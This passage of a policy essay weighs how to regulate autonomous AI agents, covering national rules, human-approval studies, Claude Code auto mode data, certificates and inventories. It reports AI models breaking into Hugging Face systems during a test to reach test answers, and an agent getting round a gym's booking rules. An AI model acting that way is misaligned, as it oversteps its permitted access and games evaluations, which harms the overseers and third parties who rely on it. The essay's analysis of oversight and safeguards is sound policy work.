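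None of these federal proposals has become law, so federal measures are mostly voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which developers can give the government early access to powerful models, but it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Hashim and colleagues still consider the administration's current approach to be licensing in effect. That approach controls which models companies may release, but customers still decide how autonomously to run them.

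### Singapore sets limits before deployment

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 and updated it in May. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts as assessing and bounding risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly.

An organisation bounds the risks by first deciding whether a task suits an agent, then limiting the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also chooses checkpoints at which a person has to approve an action, particularly one that would be hard to reverse. If firm B followed this advice, it might give its agent access to only the mailbox, the purchase orders and one bank account, and require approval before the first payment to any new supplier. The framework doesn't set a payment limit, so the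 firm would have to choose one.

The framework applies to organisations that buy an agent as well as those that build one. It is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* emphasises that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A firm that ignored the advice wouldn't break a rule about autonomy, but it might find it harder to persuade a court that it had been careful.

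Singapore's cybersecurity agency has its own guidance on securing agents, which is also voluntary. Singapore therefore covers autonomy in both a governance document and a security document.

### Australia matches oversight to the action

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology, published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard on 4 June 2026. The addendum describes best practice for government agencies. Digital Transformation Agency (2026) expects authorised staff to be able to monitor an agent in real time, adjust what it does and stop it.

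The addendum says that agents operate at varying levels of autonomy. It doesn't give these levels numbers, but Digital Transformation Agency sets out three modes of oversight:

| Mode | What people do |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve sensitive actions beforehand, such as payments, entitlements or mass notifications |
| Human on the loop | Supervise in real time and pause or override the agent |
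| Human out of the loop | Audit periodically and check samples of completed actions |

An agency can use different modes for different actions. If a government department ran the invoice agent, it could let the agent match invoices with occasional audits but have an official approve the payments. Firm B's arrangement would not follow the addendum's advice if the department treated every payment as sensitive. The addendum doesn't set a minimum amount, so the department would have to decide whether a 20-dollar stationery bill needs an official's approval.

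The addendum also calls for agents' tasks to be reversible. Payments often can't be reversed, so a department would do better to use reversibility to decide which actions an agent may take on its own.

### China divides decisions into three tiers

Three Chinese authorities, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. The guidelines divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Agents must not exceed their authorisation, and users keep the right to know what an agent is doing and to make the final decision, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

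The invoice agent's decisions could fall into all three tiers. It might match invoices to orders on its own, need standing authorisation to pay known suppliers, and leave changes to a supplier's bank details to the user. But the user's final say has little effect after a payment has gone out.

Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the guidelines as high-level opinions that prepare for a policy framework. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing requirements and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. An office invoice agent would probably count as low-risk. China also aims for 70 per cent adoption of agents across major industries by 2027, so these rules are partly meant to make agents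 acceptable enough to spread.

China's industry ministry went further on 6 November with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with a preinstalled agent. The notice covers the agent's permissions and how it carries out tasks, and adds risk assessment to the checks these devices go through before they may connect to telecoms networks, as 周 (2026) reports for Xinhua in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*. Before upgrading the agent on devices already in use, a manufacturer must prepare a plan, have experts assess it and consult on it.

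This lets the ministry act before a device reaches customers, a form of control similar to California's permits. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. The gym in the waiting-list case could have used such a declaration to refuse agents, although the agent had already found a way around one of the gym's booking rules.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan

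The United Kingdom has no general law on agents, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires extra safeguards when a significant decision about a person is made without "meaningful human involvement". The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The rule comes from EU data protection law.

If firm A used its agent to refuse customers credit, the British safeguards would apply when the agent decided alone, but not when a clerk properly considered each case. Under the EU's AI Act, the clerk's involvement wouldn't affect whether the system was classified as high-risk. The British test requires a judgement about whether the clerk's involvement was meaningful, but no scale of autonomy. It doesn't cover ordinary payments to companies, since these aren't decisions about a person.

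South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. Its definition of an AI system refers to varying levels of autonomy, but its stricter duties depend on what the system is used for. Businesses that provide AI for "high-impact" purposes such as healthcare, hiring or loan decisions must arrange human supervision. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use, and has no penalties for companies that run agents without supervision.

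### The case against new rules on autonomy

Opponents of new rules can point out that someone is already responsible when an agent causes harm. If a firm's agent overpays a supplier, the firm bears the loss and can ask for the money back. If the agent damages a customer's data, the customer can sue. Medical regulators already decide whether software may diagnose without a doctor, and financial regulators can ask banks how they control automated payments. A separate law on autonomy might only add paperwork to existing duties.

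Definitions may also go out of date before a law takes effect. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which favours independent verification of AI, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He wants a market of independent verifiers instead of fixed rules. Recent American experience gives his argument some support. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft in June 2026 and then split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. By December Trahan had revised the main safety bill.

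The most practical objection to requiring approval is that it can remove the reason for using an agent. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) raises the concern that agents can carry out transactions faster than people can supervise them. If a clerk took five minutes to review each of the 950 invoices that firm B's agent pays on its own each month, approving them all would take 79 hours, about half of a full-time job.

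Some of the benefit also comes from agents working when nobody is there. At a warehouse in Nanjing, the telecoms company ZTE uses an agent that rearranges stock at night according to the next day's orders. A ZTE vice president said this had cut the distance covered in picking items from more than 400 kilometres a month to 160 (周, 王 and 李, 2026, *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业*). If somebody had to approve every move, ZTE would need staff working at night.

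Mike Lawler, the other sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act, warns that if the United States slows down while other countries don't, it will end up using "someone else's AI". His warning is a better argument against a general pause than against his bill, which he presents as a way to deploy agents safely.

### Why liability may not be enough

The usual reply is that liability applies only after harm has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal security test and reached test answers in a production database. A Los Angeles Times columnist remarked in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that a human who did this might have committed a string of felonies, yet the incident was largely being treated as something to learn from.

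Defenders of liability can fairly answer that it also helps prevent harm, because a firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. Firm B has that reason whenever it risks its own money. The incentive is weaker if victims can't trace the harm to an agent, if each loss is too small to sue over, or if the damage is more than the firm could pay. For example, the person who lost a place in the queue for a Pilates class is unlikely to hire a lawyer. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would make it clearer whom to sue, but it wouldn't make that person's claim any larger.

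Disclosure doesn't fully solve this problem either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and other groups in telling Senate leaders that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. Their letter is about catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, so it gives only indirect support for rules on office agents. But the point applies equally to an inventory of agents, which does not by itself limit what they can do.

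The objection about definitions is strongest against laws that try to define an agent or sort agents into numbered levels of autonomy. A rule about a specific action, such as requiring a person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details, would still make sense if the software changed completely, but lawmakers would need a separate rule for each kind of action.

The objection about lost time applies mainly to requiring approval for every action. Australia's approach allows an agency to require approval only for sensitive actions and audit the rest afterwards. If a rule required approval only for payments above 10,000 euros, as firm B already does, the firm's clerk would have to approve 50 invoices a month instead of 1,000.

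## Does keeping a human in the loop make autonomous systems safer?

Firm A's clerk has to approve every invoice, while firm B's clerk approves only 50 a month and could read each one properly. Either arrangement protects the firm only if the clerk notices wrong payments, and people who check a machine's work often miss its mistakes. They do better when they have few decisions to make, can see the evidence for themselves and form their own view first.

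### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests and discount evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a classic experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges never did.

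The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students with the aid followed it 3.92 times on average.

The aid still raised the average score from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses. But a student who always followed the aid without checking the gauges would have scored 88, because it was right about 88 of the events. The students gained points by catching nearly half of the aid's 12 errors, but lost almost as many through mistakes on events where it was right.

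Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that in another simulator study, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert. They had five other indicators of fire to check, and they said afterwards that the alert alone wouldn't justify a shutdown.

Some obvious remedies have disappointing results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone, so a second signature on each payment may add less protection than expected. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events the machine hadn't flagged. The AI Act's requirement that overseers stay aware of this bias may therefore solve only part of the problem. Making people accountable may not be enough either.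 Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect, although pilots who felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

### Wrong advice from medical AI

Studies of AI advice in medicine show the same bias, though its size varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. However, the researchers had simulated the AI, giving ten correct suggestions to build trust and then making 12 of the other 40 wrong. A real product with that error rate might soon lose its users'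 trust.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a milder effect among medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, wrong AI advice made them abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion was above 25 per cent. In another 29, correct advice made them fix a wrong judgement. Time pressure made the harmful reversals more severe but not more common. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' figures.

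The design of the screen also affects how well people catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort. If firm A's clerk can approve a payment with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the firm has made mistakes more likely.

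### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks such results undermine regulation that relies on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. Second, the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the official who signs off on each decision instead of fixing the algorithm. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithm causes.

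Similarly, if the invoice agent got one payment in a hundred wrong, its provider could advise customers to have a clerk approve every payment, then blame the clerk for any errors that got through. Without the reassurance of a clerk's approval, some customers might have refused to buy the agent.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification won approval.

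People sometimes catch an algorithm's errors, which limits how strongly the first part of Green's argument can be stated. He notes a case in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes, and evidence that people do better when they decide before seeing its advice. The second part of his argument applies even when reviewers are useful. A clerk who catches half of an agent's errors is worth having, but having one is a poor reason to buy an agent that makes twice as many errors.

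Public approval makes sense for a welfare office, but it would be excessive for a firm that risks its own money when it pays suppliers. The demand for evidence is easier to apply to firms, because they can test whether their clerks catch errors.

### How people approve agents' actions

Green wrote about algorithms that help officials decide individual cases, but agents can ask for permission many times an hour. Users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of its requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 3 per cent were bad.

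Planting an error is a better test of human oversight. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

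The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own product. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of the company's claim to have largely stopped prompt injection.

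People without software backgrounds did much better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions by an AI agent during a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, and participants approved 40.3 per cent of these. They may have wanted some of these actions, since 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32 per cent.

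Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, and each request described in plain language the data, recipient or amount involved. This may explain why they caught more than Anthropic's testers, though the people and tasks also differed.

Another 35 of Yan's participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 66.8 per cent of the time. Some of this group joined after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison with the other participants. Still, letting users write their own rules doesn't guarantee that they will set firm limits.

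Some developers say they review AI agents' permission requests less carefully over time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 of them answered questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful. This fits with Anthropic's earlier finding that experienced users let Claude Code run without approval more often, although they also interrupted it more.

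Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70 per cent among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 per cent among those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check the remaining approval requests less closely. The results are self-reported and the sample wasn't designed to be representative, but developers have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

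Some companies are now giving up on having users approve every action. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had already chosen another default. In this mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar mode that interrupts the user in only about 7 per cent of chats.

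### What 400 approvals a day would cost

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Suppose firm A grows until its agent prepares 400 payments a day, and 1 per cent of them, or four a day, are wrong. At 30 seconds each, the clerk needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to review them all.

| How well the clerk checks | Errors caught per day | Errors missed per day | Errors missed in 250 working days |
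|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90 per cent all day | 3.6 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Catches 90 per cent in the first hour and 50 per cent after that | 2.5 | 1.5 | 380 |
| Catches 17 per cent of errors in the first 50 payments and 5 per cent after that, like Anthropic's testers | 0.3 | 3.7 | 935 |

If each missed error cost the firm 800 euros, the drop in attention between the first and second rows would cost it 224,000 euros a year. The rates in those rows are invented, and checking an invoice differs from checking a computer command. But all three clerks would spend the same time on the job, and their managers would see nearly the same number of approvals. A clerk would also be tempted to speed up, because spending ten seconds on each payment would free more than two hours a day.

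The firm could instead have the clerk examine the 20 most suspicious payments for five minutes each, which would take 100 minutes, half as long as before. Suppose the clerk caught 90 per cent of the errors among those 20. The firm would then do better than in the second row as long as those 20 included at least 69 per cent of the day's wrong payments. Selecting payments by size and by changes in bank details would probably find many frauds, but it could miss small errors in bills from familiar suppliers.

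### When review does reduce errors

Physicians who had already written down a correct answer usually kept it when an AI system gave a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6 per cent.

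Physicians resisted the AI's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source did. A clerk should therefore see the original invoice and purchase order, because an agent that misreads an invoice may also produce a convincing summary of why the payment is correct.

The study's figures also imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later trial in which clinicians working with AI beat those using conventional resources, but the researchers couldn't show that the clinicians with AI beat the AI alone. So a reviewer can make a good system less accurate on average. Review may still be worthwhile, because average accuracy gives harmless and fatal mistakes equal weight, and catching a fatal mistake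 may justify adding some harmless ones.

People also pay more attention to decisions that are few and important. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions. Some users may have changed their minds rather than found a mistake in the plan, but the rejections suggest that users read the plans. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

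A reviewer's attention is useless if they can't act on what they notice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found five that users couldn't easily interrupt or redirect once a task had started. Twelve gave users no way to monitor usage, or notified them only when they had reached a limit. By contrast, the maintainer who rejected the malicious code in the British test had full power to refuse it and no stake in the agent's task.

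### Limits that don't depend on attention

Some safeguards still work when the clerk is tired or on holiday.

| Safeguard | Example for the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The bank refuses payments above a daily total | Losses below the cap still get through |
| Restricted tools | The agent can't edit suppliers' bank details | The firm has to update permissions as tasks change |
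| Reversible actions | The bank holds each payment for 24 hours | Somebody still has to notice the error in time |
| Automatic stop | The agent stops after three mismatched invoices in a row | False alarms, and errors that look normal |

The case for spending caps rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. If a firm normally makes 400 payments a day averaging 800 euros, its overall daily cap has to exceed 320,000 euros, and a thief could steal a great deal before reaching it. A separate cap of 5,000 euros a day on payments to accounts the firm has never paid before would limit theft through new accounts to 35,000 euros a week, even if nobody checked the payments. This second cap wouldn't stop the agent from overpaying a familiar supplier.

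Restricting an agent's tools can prevent an action altogether. Willison prefers this approach for coding agents because he doubts that an automated check could recognise every malicious package. Anthropic considers isolated environments safe but hard to maintain, since users have to configure each new capability and some tasks need access to the wider network. Users who can loosen the restrictions themselves may do so out of fatigue. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code.

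People have time to correct an AI system's mistakes when its actions can be undone. Claude Code can edit files inside a project without the automated check because developers can review and undo those edits later. Holding payments for a day would give firm B a similar opportunity, but it would only postpone a loss if nobody reviewed the payments in that time. The delay would cause little trouble when invoices aren't due for weeks.

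Designers of automatic stops have to balance missed dangers against false alarms. In auto mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, the invoice agent would raise one or two false alarms a day, which a clerk could easily handle. A faster filter, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent, which would mean 34 false alarms a day and a new source of fatigue.

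The same automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic says the check shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The company's 89 per cent result is therefore a good reason to use automated checks on routine actions, but not to remove people from the most serious decisions.

### What a rule could sensibly demand

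Requiring a person to approve every action would be a mistake for agents that act often. It could even make an agent less safe if it led the company to drop its automated check. A rule could more usefully require a way for people to stop the agent quickly and limits the agent can't change, such as a payment cap enforced by the bank.

It could then reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, involve large sums or affect people who never agreed to the agent's use. For the invoice agent, these might be the first payment to a new account and any payment above 10,000 euros. The reviewer would need the original documents, enough time to read them and the authority to refuse. For difficult judgements, the reviewer should also record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

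Firms should also have to show that their approval step works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long reviewers take, how often they reject or edit proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also recommends planting harmless errors and blocking them before they take effect. Firm A could plant 20 a month and require the clerk to catch at least 16. A clerk who catches half of such errors on average would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing.

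The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or the clerk might learn to spot only the tests. The required score should also depend on how much a missed error could cost. If the clerk kept failing, the firm could send fewer payments for approval or tighten the agent's limits. Until it made one of these changes, a regulator should treat firm A's agent as one that pays invoices without approval, even if the firm's written policy requires approval.

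## Can an inventory entry trigger a safety duty?

Reclassifying firm A's agent would change nothing unless the rules were stricter for agents that pay without approval than for agents that don't. A rule could make firms record how far each agent acts alone and base safety requirements on that record. Financial regulators in Canada and Singapore will soon expect banks and insurers to do something close to this by listing their AI systems, rating each one's risk partly by its autonomy, and controlling the riskier ones more strictly.

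### Certificates that state a maximum level

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what the user still has to do. They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers of agents. That body could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a company.

The developer first submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, in which engineers set out what must be true for a system to be safe in a particular setting and why they believe it is true. The certifier then runs its own private tests. If the agent behaves as the case describes, the certifier issues the certificate. Otherwise, the developer has to revise the agent or the argument.

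The certificate states the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. Other developers and agents can read it in the agent's metadata. It has no fixed term but lapses if the specifications or the environment change, for example when the agent gains a tool that can edit a database. The developer must then repeat the procedure, though it may be faster for a minor update.

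Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent certified at level 4 or 5 might need more rigorous testing of its long-term planning, while developers of a level 2 or 3 agent might concentrate on how it decides when to consult the user. They don't attach legal duties to the levels, but a lawmaker could turn these suggestions into requirements.

The certificate would be little use for telling firms A and B apart, because it goes to the developer and both firms' agents are at level 4. If the payment limit counted as part of the agent's environment, each customer would need its own certificate and would have to renew it whenever the limit changed. Developers would also have to renew their certificates often because they update their models frequently.

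### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues start from the needs of people who encounter somebody else's agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses three ways to make agents more visible: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Their *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) develops the idea of identifiers. Each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, would have its own ID, and anyone dealing with that instance could look up information attached to the ID. They compare this to aviation, where an ID identifies a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other aircraft of that type.

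The information attached to an ID could include safety certifications, so an autonomy certificate would qualify. Investigators could also use this information to find out whom to question after an incident, and victims could use it to find out whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning agent. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where AI systems can have large effects, such as when they make financial transactions or contact real people.

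In the Pilates case, an ID would have let the gym recognise Bird's agent and stop it from cancelling bookings. But an agent that presents no ID can look like an ordinary customer, so the gym would also need a way to detect unidentified agents. An ID is more useful at a bank, which can refuse any login it didn't issue.

Other proposals would register whole agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have organisations keep an inventory of their agents, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping a registry and denying access to any agent missing from it. Neither proposal attaches heavier duties to agents that act more autonomously.

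### Inventories that feed a risk rating

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks and insurers. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers the models these institutions use, including AI. It calls for an inventory with these fields:

| Models | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| Every identified model | ID, name, key features and use, risk rating, owner, developer, origin |
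| Models with more than negligible risk, in addition | Version, deployment date, reviewer, approver, dependencies, data sources, approved uses, limitations, date of last review, monitoring status, date of next review |

None of these fields records autonomy, but it is considered in the model's risk rating. OSFI lists "model complexity or level of autonomy" as one of several qualitative factors in that rating, along with business purpose and effects on customers. The rating determines how often and how thoroughly the institution reviews and monitors the model, how much it documents, and how senior the model's approver must be. It also helps determine any limits on the model's use.

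Autonomy can trigger safety duties without having its own entry in the inventory. The drawback is that a security team searching for "high risk" would find both models that act alone and models that only advise on large loans, and would still have to tell them apart.

OSFI also bases the rating on inherent risk, before controls. If a bank ran the invoice agent, it could treat a clerk's approval as part of the agent's level of autonomy, which would lower the rating, or as a control, which wouldn't. OSFI doesn't specify which. Singapore's draft guidelines of November 2025 addressed this problem by having firms rate risk both before and after controls, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* explains. Firms A and B could then have the same inherent rating, but firm A would have a lower residual rating if its clerk's review was effective.

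The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, studied banks' practices in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The banks' inventories generally listed each system's purpose, approved scope, jurisdiction, dependencies, risk rating and responsible staff, and might add the provider and version for third-party AI. Most banks based the risk rating on impact, complexity and "reliance", which took into account the autonomy granted to the system or the level of human involvement. Banks required independent validation or review before deploying higher-risk systems, but most relied on peer review for lower-risk ones.

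On 7 October 2026 MAS issued guidelines for all financial institutions. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, an institution's AI inventory should include approved uses, training data and the people accountable, and its risk assessment should consider how much autonomy it has granted the AI. MAS expects institutions to have both in place from October 2027, but it expects the testing, monitoring and human control that depend on them only from October 2028. An institution could therefore know that an agent was high-risk up to a year before MAS expected it to have the full set of controls. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

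Companies can do much the same without a regulator. ExxonMobil has run an intake process with risk questionnaires, trained advisers and a dashboard of AI projects for two years. Zheng and colleagues would add a permitted level of autonomy to this process, and they expect most agents to stay at the lowest three of their five levels.

### When the rating decides how much a person must do

Canada's federal government links a rating to human involvement more directly. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts an automated decision system into use. This questionnaire uses weighted questions on topics such as the system's design, its data and the type of decision. The score places the system at an impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). Levels 2 to 4 require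 peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Systems at levels 1 and 2 may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels 3 and 4 a person must make the final decision.

The department first establishes how much harm a decision could do, then uses the result to limit how autonomously the system may act. This seems better than starting from autonomy where the stakes vary widely, because an agent that orders stationery unattended is highly autonomous but nearly harmless.

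Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department can't avoid the directive by adding an official. Carrying out the required safeguards doesn't lower a system's impact level, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

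As of 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* told departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they didn't know an answer. This instruction works less well because a department that never asked its supplier for the answer could end up with lighter duties than one that did.

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires them to identify "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these uses before deployment, assess their impact, keep monitoring them and provide human oversight. They must stop any use that doesn't comply unless it has a waiver. Here too, the duties depend mainly on the effect of the decision rather than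 on a graded level of autonomy.

### A joint rule for the invoice agent

For the invoice agent, the rule could be much simpler because it would cover only payments, and the potential losses are measured in euros. The bank is the best place to keep the record because it already handles every payment and can enforce what the firm enters. Before an agent could start payments, the firm would have to get it a separate login and file a short entry.

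The provider would declare:

- what the agent can do with payments and supplier records
- its default approval setting and the most autonomous one available
- its version, with a reference to the SBOM

The deployer would declare:

- the largest payment and the largest daily total the agent may make alone
- who approves everything else
- who can stop the agent

The deployer's answers would put the agent at one of three levels.

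| Level | What the agent may do | What duty follows |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Prepare payments for a person to approve | The bank requires that person's code for every payment, and the firm tests the approval step with planted errors |
| Limited | Pay alone up to the declared limits | The bank enforces the limits and requires a person's code for the first payment to any new account, and the firm checks one in 20 unattended payments afterwards |
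| Open | Pay alone without limits | The bank withholds the login until an outside assessor has approved the arrangement |

A blank or "unknown" answer would count as open, so that not knowing the answer never led to lighter duties. Firm A would be at the approved level. Firm B would be at the limited level, with limits of, say, 10,000 euros per invoice and 40,000 euros per day. Its agent pays about 36,000 euros on its own on an average working day, so on busy days some invoices would have to wait for the clerk or the next morning.

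The firm would have to update its entry before raising a limit, removing an approval step or giving the agent a tool that can change suppliers' bank details. The provider would have to notify its customers if an update added a new kind of action or removed an approval option, but not for bug fixes. The bank would check the limits automatically. The firm's auditor would review the planted-error results and the sample checks once a year, and the financial regulator would inspect some of the banks and firms.

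### False entries and later changes

Firm B couldn't lie about its payment limit, because the bank would enforce whatever figure the firm entered. If the firm declared that a person approves every payment, the bank would refuse any payment without that person's code. This is a considerable advantage over an inventory entry that somebody has to check against the facts later.

The firm could still cheat by letting the agent use the clerk's login and code. The bank might notice 40 approvals in a minute or a clerk who works at three in the morning, but an agent could avoid both by spacing out its approvals and keeping to office hours. The rule would need a penalty for hiding an agent, and some firms would probably still avoid being caught. Even at an honest firm, a clerk may approve everything without looking, which is why the approved level includes planted errors.

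The sample checks at the limited level are a fairly weak test. Suppose 1 per cent of firm B's 950 unattended payments each month are wrong. Even if the reviewer recognised every error, a one-in-20 sample would have only about a 39 per cent chance of including one in a given month, rising to about 95 per cent over six months. The checks would eventually reveal a persistent fault but miss most individual losses, so the limits matter more than the checks.

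The limit and the inventory entry would be the same setting, so nobody could change the limit after filing without also changing the entry. But an attacker who took over a manager's account could raise the limit. The bank should therefore require a second person to confirm any increase and wait a day before applying it. Reductions should take effect immediately.

The bank would still not see the instructions inside the agent. Firm B might tell its agent to query any invoice that differs from the order by more than 5 per cent, then raise the threshold to 20 per cent when suppliers complain. The entry would stay the same and the agent would overpay more often, though never by more than the limits allow.

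Providers can also change a product without telling anyone. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial and related firms in Asia, told MAS that its members worry about frequent changes made without notice to the AI products they buy. It wanted notification duties to apply only to directly contracted providers of general-purpose AI, such as the makers of ChatGPT. That would exclude the provider of an invoice agent built on someone else's model, even though an update to the agent could remove an approval step.

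### Who may see the record

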